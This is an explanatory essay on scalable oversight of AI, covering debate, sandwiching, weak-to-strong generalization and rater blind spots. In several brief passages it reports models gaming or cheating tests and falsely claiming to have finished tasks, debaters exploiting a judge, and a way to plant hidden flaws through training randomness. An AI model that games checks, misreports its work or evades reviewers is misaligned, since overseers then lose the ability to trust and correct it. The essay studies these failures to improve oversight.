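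Cotra hoped that methods that work in this setting would still work when no human expert could check the results. One commenter doubted this and compared the problem to a business owner and a lawyer writing a contract together. The owner knows what they want and the lawyer knows the law. Although people have worked this way for centuries, an owner who was also a legal expert would still usually get a better contract.

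Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first test, now mainly of historical interest, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People answered 100 specialized exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and 100 questions about long stories from QuALITY, with only five minutes for each story question. They could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model as much as they liked.

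| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

By these figures, the model's help closed about 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions, and 63% on the stories. The first percentage is particularly rough, because the expert score for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of specialists would score. Each result also comes from only four people. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant from each task for scoring above 80% without help, since the experiment needed people who knew less than the model.

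The participants learned to ask about each option separately and to restart the conversation when they suspected an error. But they saw the correct answer after every question, so they could tell which strategies worked. Someone rating cardiology answers without medical training gets no such feedback. Even with this feedback, the participants became overconfident. The group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 exam questions, and about 16 of those answers were wrong. The experiment covered only answering questions, and nobody trained a model on the results.

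### Debate about a text the judge cannot read

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Supporters hope that each model will expose the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this on QuALITY stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read the story but the judges could not. For comparison, judges also questioned a single model, called a consultant, which argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time.

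| Judge's help | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

Guessing would get 50%. In earlier work on the same kind of question, people who had read the stories scored about 89%, so debate brought the human judges close to that level. However, Khan and colleagues kept only questions with clear answers, and they expected people who had read the stories to score higher than 89% on those.

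The team then generated several arguments and chose the one most likely to convince a judge. This made model judges more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard from a single consultant, because the selection helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Wen and colleagues' raters also saw only one side of the argument, and they approved more wrong answers after the model had been trained for approval. Debate may protect the judge because the opponent also becomes more persuasive.

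The judges also had the help of a program that marked quotations as genuine if they appeared in the story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, the debater defending the wrong answer could have invented a different plot. The 88% therefore reflects both the debate and this automatic check.

### Debate when the judge lacks skill

A patient may be able to read a medical paper but not judge it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate in this situation, with weaker models as the judges. The nine tasks included mathematics, logic and GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Kenton and colleagues ran GPQA in two versions. In one, only the debaters could read an article that explained the answer. In the other, nobody had an article, so the judge had less knowledge and weaker reasoning than the debaters but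 the same access to sources.

Debate helped most judges when the debaters had a hidden article. When no debater had one, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better without one. Debate still beat a single consultant on every kind of task, but a consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. Cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, so hearing both sides may matter more than hearing the debaters respond to each other.

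Kenton and colleagues also tested a consultant that argued for the answer it had chosen itself, which is closer to how people use models. The judge was equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. In Rad and colleagues' terms, J was close to zero, so training on these verdicts would not teach a model to correct its mistakes. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

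In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges without hiding any text from them. Non-experts chose between two statements about an obscure development in science or technology, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after arguments from a single consultant.

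This is encouraging but weaker than the headline result makes it look. The judges who read debates began below 50%, so anything that made them abandon their first choice and guess would also have raised their accuracy. Those who heard a consultant began at about 50%, so guessing would not have raised theirs. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 92 debate judges. If so, the margin of error on their final score of 57.6% is about ten points, and the score isn't clearly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant. The best result came from groups in which more confident judges' votes counted for more, where accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

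Model judges gave mixed results here too. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. A developer who replaced human judges with models to save money might lose the benefit of debate.

Debate depends on true answers being easier to defend than false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives a reason for caution about this assumption. In its experiments, a single model argued with a person. When people weren't confident initially, models were equally persuasive arguing for truths and falsehoods. Arguing for a falsehood was less effective only with people who were already confident of the truth, and they need the least help. An opposing debater might restore some of truth's advantage, but these experiments didn't include one.

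In all of these tests, researchers told already trained models to debate. More recent work uses debate to train models. According to Carro and colleagues, one 2026 experiment improved mathematical reasoning by rewarding models for convincing a weaker model judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, models showed less reward hacking after debate training than after ordinary training on a model's ratings.

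### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Good ratings matter less if a model can learn the right lesson from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with a small model in place of the human rater. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered,

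PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model with correct labels − weak teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its teacher's answers would score 60% and recover none.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap between the weaker model's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct labels. The share rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded GPT-4 for confident predictions. Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the strong model already knows how to do the task, so the labels only have to indicate which task it is.

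Recovery was particularly poor on the preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward model, the case closest to RLHF. This may be because preferences mix accuracy with tone and taste, so the strong model has no clear representation of them to rely on when a label is wrong. Consistent with this, the best method for preferences trained the model further to predict text, without labels, which could have helped it form such a representation first.

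Later work has found other limits. The theory in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) implies that a student trained for too long will learn its teacher's errors. In the experiments of *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), students improved more when the teacher was closer to them in size, which is discouraging for supervising far more capable systems. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) covers teachers that label data unlike their training data. For 11 of 19 kinds of image distortion, the student did worse than its teacher. A general practitioner who rates answers about rare diseases may be in a similar position to those teachers.

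In 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI agents could find better training methods for this problem. Its *Automated alignment researchers* reports that two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models in seven days, and that Claude agents then closed almost all of the rest in five. The agents worked with chat preferences, the kind of data on which Burns and colleagues had done poorly. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. The agents could submit their attempts to an evaluation server, which may have helped them find methods that suited this particular test. Measuring how much of the gap has been recovered requires correct answers, so people supervising a model on questions they can't answer would have no such server.

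The rater in all of these experiments is a model, whose mistakes may not resemble a person's. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgments, so they might copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. Their strong models were also pretrained on a great deal of competent human writing about similar tasks, and no comparable writing exists for problems that no human can solve. Burns and colleagues suggest that later studies could use people with limited knowledge, such as eight-year-old pupils, as the raters.

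### Laypeople and trained raters on the same replies

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared raters with real differences in training. GPT-5.6 replied to Reddit posts by people who were upset or wanted advice, once with no special instructions, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Two clinically trained raters and 94 members of the public then assessed replies from the same set with similar checklists. One item was whether the reply endorsed the user's view of what had happened or who was to blame, rather than comforting them or offering another way to see it.

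Both trained raters found endorsement in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters noticed it in 18 of them (60%). With so few instances, the true share could be from about 42% to 75%. The lay raters noticed 86% of instances of comforting. They did worse on endorsement even though the checklist told them to look for it, unlike an ordinary preference rating.

A rater who misses an endorsement hasn't necessarily approved an error, because the user may be right about what happened. The trained raters also had trouble agreeing on this item, with a kappa of only 0.40, compared with 0.80 for comforting. The 30 instances are those they agreed on, so these may be more obvious than most, and laypeople might miss a larger share of subtle endorsements.

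The ratings of helpfulness matter more for training. Two other models assessed the larger set of replies and found that friend-style replies agreed with the user's account of events 13 percentage points more often than therapist-style ones. Yet laypeople rated the two styles almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. A reward model trained on such ratings would probably score the two styles about the same. This suggests a milder problem than raters who reward agreement, because training wouldn't necessarily make a model more sycophantic, though it wouldn't correct one that already was.

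### Training one model on expert ratings and another on lay ratings

Chi and colleagues compared raters but didn't train a model on their ratings, so their study can't show how much the difference between raters would affect a trained model. The full sandwiching design in Bowman and colleagues' paper includes the comparison needed to measure this, between a model trained by non-experts and one trained by experts. A medical version could train identical copies of one model on the same paired replies to medical questions, changing only the ratings.

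| Ratings used in training | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ample time and sources | The standard for the other versions |
| Doctors with three minutes per pair | The effect of haste |
| Laypeople with ample time and the same sources | The effect of missing knowledge |
| The unhurried doctors' ratings, with some reversed at random | The effect of random mistakes |

The last version would show whether the pattern of laypeople's mistakes matters or only their number. If laypeople disagreed with the unhurried doctors on 30% of pairs, the researchers would reverse a random 30% of the doctors' choices. If the model trained on lay ratings were still worse than the one trained on the partly reversed ratings, it would probably have learned from a mistake that laypeople make consistently, such as trusting a confident tone.

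Specialists who supplied none of the training ratings would then mark the finished models' answers, because a model can learn the habits of particular raters. They would use a key written before training began and would not know which model wrote each answer. They would check for omissions, fabricated references and agreement with false premises, and record how often each model answers "I don't know". Laypeople and doctors would also rate the answers. If training on lay ratings teaches a model to hide its errors, laypeople should approve more wrong answers from that model than from the others.

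If all four models made about the same number of errors, ratings would probably have little influence on medical accuracy in this kind of training, and the errors would come from pretraining or elsewhere. A small difference would be hard to detect. To reliably distinguish a 20% error rate from a 25% one, researchers would need roughly 1,100 questions for each model, or fewer if every model answered the same ones. They would also need to repeat the training several times, since two runs on identical ratings can give different results.

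A large laboratory could afford the ratings. If doctors spent five minutes on each pair, rating 10,000 pairs would take about 830 hours and cost roughly $90,000 to $210,000 at the rates Mercor advertises. Marking the finished models would add to this cost.

Researchers could repeat the experiment in law, mathematics and code to compare the fields. Before training starts, they could measure how many errors laypeople miss in each field, and then check whether lay ratings do the most damage where laypeople miss the most.

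## What today's gaps can and cannot show about superhuman systems

Physicians, lawyers and programmers miss errors in models' work today. Concluding from this that people will fail to supervise systems that surpass every human takes several more steps, some much better supported than others.

1. People who rate or review models' work approve many wrong answers in fields where checking is hard.
2. They do this mainly because the work is hard to judge, so more time and better sources wouldn't prevent it.
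3. Training on their approval teaches models to make the errors people miss, or at least leaves those errors in place.
4. People will find a superhuman system's errors at least as hard to spot.
5. Nothing that developers add in the meantime, such as AI assistants for the overseers, will make up the difference.

If all five are true, people will approve the errors of superhuman systems and training will reinforce them.

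There is good evidence that reviewers approve wrong answers, but much less evidence about raters. The claim about training rests mostly on experiments with small models, and critics dispute part of the best-known experiment. Steps 2 and 5 are the weakest. In most of the studies, reviewers were short of time, sources or motivation, so it's hard to tell how many errors they missed because the work was difficult. Nobody can yet test whether future tools will be good enough.

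If each of the five steps independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about a third. That isn't very reassuring, because oversight could also fail in other ways. A developer also doesn't need to accept the whole argument to have a reason for caution. Jan Leike, then working on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI, defended the company's strategy in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), but he also wrote there that the burden of proof is always on showing that a new system is sufficiently aligned. By that standard, a real possibility that the tools will fall short is enough reason to test them first.

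### Why the problem could carry over or get worse

Casper and colleagues support the argument most directly. They call people's inability to judge hard tasks a fundamental limit of RLHF, meaning that overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They expect the limit to matter most for superhuman models, because it is very hard to model the mistakes people make when judging them. Developers can't correct for raters' mistakes without being able to predict them. Casper and colleagues also consider people's tendency to be misled a fundamental limit.

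Casper and colleagues' evidence is more modest than the word "fundamental" suggests. It includes the experiment with model-written summaries and another in which people missed security flaws introduced by a coding assistant. A careful expert could probably find most errors of both kinds. A fundamental limit of RLHF also isn't a limit of all oversight, and they recommend making up for it with other safety measures.

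A failure across a small gap in ability seems likely to persist across a larger one. Leike similarly argues that developers who can't align today's models shouldn't expect to align smarter ones, and that success today wouldn't guarantee success later. This reasoning assumes that overseers' effort and tools stay the same.

Existing miss rates do not rise consistently with the gap in ability. The physicians in Biro's study missed two-thirds of the errors in routine messages, while the judges of competition proofs, who often had official solutions, may have missed only about a tenth. Checking a proof is harder than noticing a misspelled drug name, so working conditions probably mattered more than the difficulty of the task. To predict miss rates across a larger gap, researchers would need to measure them at several gaps while keeping time and tools constant.

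There are also reasons to expect errors to become harder to find. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next model is safe. They argue that training for approval will concentrate the agents' mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents will also produce more work than people can read carefully, and may eventually use arguments no person can follow.

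Some bad behaviour already seems to get worse on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Developers could recognize these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible.

Collecting more evidence may not help much if all of it depends on the same assumption. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption and would all clear the model if that assumption were false. If the assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten clear the model is about 5%. Bowkis and colleagues worry that AI-written studies will share more of their errors than human-written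 ones, because the AI agents writing them have the same training.

### Why today's evidence may look too bleak

Ordinary effort, such as reading a drafted reply more closely or looking up a cited case, would prevent many of the failures in medicine and law. The physicians in the NOHARM study lost marks largely by leaving out a model's good advice, which is a different problem from approving its mistakes.

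People supervising a very powerful system would presumably also get more help than a doctor checking messages between appointments. Leike reports that a model trained to criticize answers helped people find 50% more flaws, although it wasn't superhuman at the task. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he explains that confirming a bug a model has pointed out is much easier than finding it.

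Developers could also choose and train judges more carefully, or require a model to identify the decisions its conclusion depends on. Bowkis and colleagues suggest both, but doubt that these measures would be enough for the hardest judgments.

The argument from today's failures also depends on ratings remaining an important part of training. Developers may instead rely more on automatic checks and hope that what a model learns from them carries over to work that no program can check. Bowkis and colleagues are sceptical that it will. Models have become good at some tasks without clear right answers, such as writing, but ratings may explain that success, because people can judge writing fairly reliably.

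### Why today's evidence may look too hopeful

We know about the errors in these studies because a panel of specialists, a case-law database or a proof checker eventually showed that the first reader was wrong. OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, and experts then judged that one of the proofs the company had been confident in was incorrect, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. If a system surpassed every expert, a mistake like this might go undetected and be counted as a success.

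Oversight could then seem to improve while it was getting worse. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and raters approve 60 of them. Experts recognize only 50 of the 100 as wrong, including all 40 that the raters rejected. A study using the experts' judgments would report a false-approval rate of 20% (10 of 50), when the true rate is 60%.

Later events often reveal errors that experts miss. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they abandoned the idea after new experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this kind of correction, because if researchers wrongly judge a system safe, they may find out only after it is deployed, and the result could be catastrophic.

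Current models also learned from human writing, so many of their errors take a familiar form. An invented court case, for example, comes with a volume and page number that a reader can look up. Other mistakes may be unlike any a person would make. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes a test for scheming, which means secretly pursuing a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model taking the test could learn its purpose from the file name. A human researcher probably wouldn't make this mistake, so a reviewer might not look for it.

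Most of the errors in these studies also weren't designed to get past the person checking. Suppose a reviewer reads a random tenth of a program. If the program contains 20 accidental faults, the reviewer has an 88% chance of reading at least one faulty passage. With a single fault, the chance is 10%, and a system that could predict which parts the reviewer would skip could reduce it to zero by putting the fault there. Training for approval can push errors towards the places people don't check, even without any intent to deceive, but deliberate deception would probably be harder to catch.

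Leike gives an example from AI research. Someone who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would see nothing wrong with the code. He adds that reviewers can't safely test code by running it if it might contain an attack. In that situation, rewriting the program could be easier than finding the flaw.

### Is checking easier than producing?

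Whether overseers can keep up depends partly on whether judging work takes less ability than doing it. Leike thinks it usually does. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which people can quickly check is working.

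Leike also applies the principle to research. By his estimate, a paper for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. Yet reviewing committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree and be wrong. Leike claims only that the principle holds for getting a paper into the conference, which may not be the same as advancing knowledge.

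He acknowledges exceptions. Buyers can't judge a nutritional supplement without laboratory equipment, and the market is often full of poor products. Writing your own signature is also easier than telling whether someone else forged it.

Sceptics can answer that everyday examples of work that is easier to check than to do are a biased sample, because people prefer to delegate work whose results they can check. Computer science also has examples where checking is harder. It is easy to write a program that prints a word and stops, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. A supervisor could reasonably refuse any program that isn't obviously fine and ask for a clearer one, provided a clear version exists and the system can't make a faulty program look clear.

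Much of the disagreement comes from treating confirming that a flaw exists as the same task as confirming that none remains. A single example is enough to confirm a flaw, but confirming that none remains requires ruling out every possibility. If an AI assistant finds ten real bugs and a programmer fixes them all, the code may still contain an eleventh. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments had the same imbalance.

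*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which discusses AI in university mathematics, reaches a similar view. It argues that overseers need little competence where an easy, limited check exists, but otherwise need to be fully competent in the subject. It also argues that AI is most useful on exactly the tasks that have no such check.

Mathematical proofs mostly support Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation, particularly formal proofs that Lean can check. Checking an ordinary proof by reading it is harder, but it usually takes a specialist far less time than discovering one. That saving may disappear for a reader with less training. *Ascertaining Learning* points out that a student who can state the formal ε–δ definition used in calculus, but can't apply it, may struggle to validate an argument that depends on it.

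Checking a proof also doesn't establish that the result is new. Scientific American reports that experts disputed the novelty of OpenAI's August results. To do so, they only had to point to earlier work with the same ideas, while confirming the novelty would have required ruling out relevant progress anywhere in the literature.

Legal citations also support Leike's claim that checking work is easier than producing it, since looking up one case and reading it normally takes less time than finding it among thousands. Confirming that a brief hasn't left out an important opposing case is much harder, because the reviewer may have to repeat the research. Courts have also fined lawyers for invented citations, which shows that people sometimes skip even a quick check.

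The sceptics have the better case on treatment plans, because checking a plan for omissions takes most of the work of writing one. An AI assistant could help by flagging omissions, such as a drug started without a necessary kidney test. The doctor can probably confirm an omission like that quickly, but still can't tell whether the assistant has found them all. Seeing how the patient does helps only a little, because some patients recover despite a poor plan and others get worse despite a good one.

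The most important question about a superhuman system is whether it will behave safely in every situation it might face. Answering it is more like checking a treatment plan for omissions than looking up a citation.

### The differences that Burns and colleagues list

Burns and colleagues ran further experiments on the two differences that could make their results look too hopeful. Future models may copy human mistakes more easily, and they may have no human examples of superhuman work to learn from.

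"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested an extreme case in which the strong model could easily copy its small supervisor. It added the supervisor's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same sentence with "incorrect". The strong model then recovered only about 0.2% of the performance gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. With the extra reward for confident predictions, it recovered about 5% instead of 80%, though the 5% is very uncertain.

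The added sentence resembles a user giving an opinion before asking for an answer. Because the training label always matched that opinion, the strong model could earn a perfect training score by agreeing with it. The model agreed even where it could have learned to do better, which is close to sycophancy.

Consistent mistakes in the labels did more harm than the same number of random ones, as in the experiments with faulty automatic checkers. When the wrong labels fell on random questions, the strong model could often learn to do better than its supervisor, but when they fell on the longest questions, it quickly learned the error.

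Burns and colleagues used photographs to test whether a model can generalize beyond a weak supervisor without having seen labelled examples beforehand. AlexNet, an older image classifier, supervised newer models that had learned from images without labels. The newer models still recovered about half the performance gap. But people recognize objects in photographs very well, so the experiment doesn't cover abilities that no human has.

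Burns and colleagues also list assumptions that a safety plan based on this method would need. Pretrained models must not already be deceptive, and progress must be gradual enough for people to use moderately superhuman models to solve the problem before far stronger ones arrive. The gap between supervisor and model might have to be limited, perhaps to a factor of 10,000 in effective computing power. The team doesn't claim that these assumptions are true and says researchers need to test them.

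### Whether developers already face work they can't check

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, considered this question in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) and answered "no, not really". He wrote that people could still understand what models were doing by reading transcripts of their work. Some transcripts were long and complex enough that AI assistance was useful, but the models weren't doing anything fundamentally beyond human understanding.

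Some work from 2026 comes closer. At least one mathematician found some of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts nearly unreadable. This doesn't contradict Hubinger, who was writing about whether people can spot harmful behaviour, and other specialists may be able to follow the manuscripts with enough time. But there are too many for experts to read carefully, which fits Bodkin and colleagues' warning about the volume of AI output.

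Hubinger expects that as models become more capable, developers will no longer have correct answers to check them against. Developers would then need a training method they could trust without reliably checking its results. He suggests testing such methods on models that researchers have deliberately given a known fault, so that they can measure success. He also recommends studying models' internal activity, because a more capable model may get better at behaving well during a test without getting better at hiding its thinking.

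A more optimistic reply to *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* argues that well-behaved models can monitor successors that are only slightly smarter, and that each new model will be less capable than its monitor for most of its training. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes research on similar proposals, in which weaker but trusted models monitor stronger ones.

Small steps make it easier for each generation of models to align the next, but mistakes can accumulate. If each generation had a 95% chance of success, and one failure spoiled everything after it, ten handovers would all succeed only about 60% of the time. This approach also assumes that the current model is aligned, which people would have to establish at each step. Bowkis and colleagues think that an undetected error in that judgment could leave developers confident in an unsafe system.

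Leike remained optimistic in 2026, writing in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He also notes worrying behaviour in early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on test cases and o3 lied a lot. People could detect both problems, so these cases are better evidence about correcting visible faults than about finding hidden ones.

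Bowkis and colleagues see little progress so far in training models for tasks that people judge badly. They suggest more experiments on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, as in sandwiching. They also suggest using research questions that were answered only after a model's training data ended. Supervisors who hadn't seen the answers could judge the model's conclusions, and researchers could compare the supervisors' verdicts with the later findings. This would rely less on one panel of experts for the answers, but it would still cover only questions that people eventually answered.
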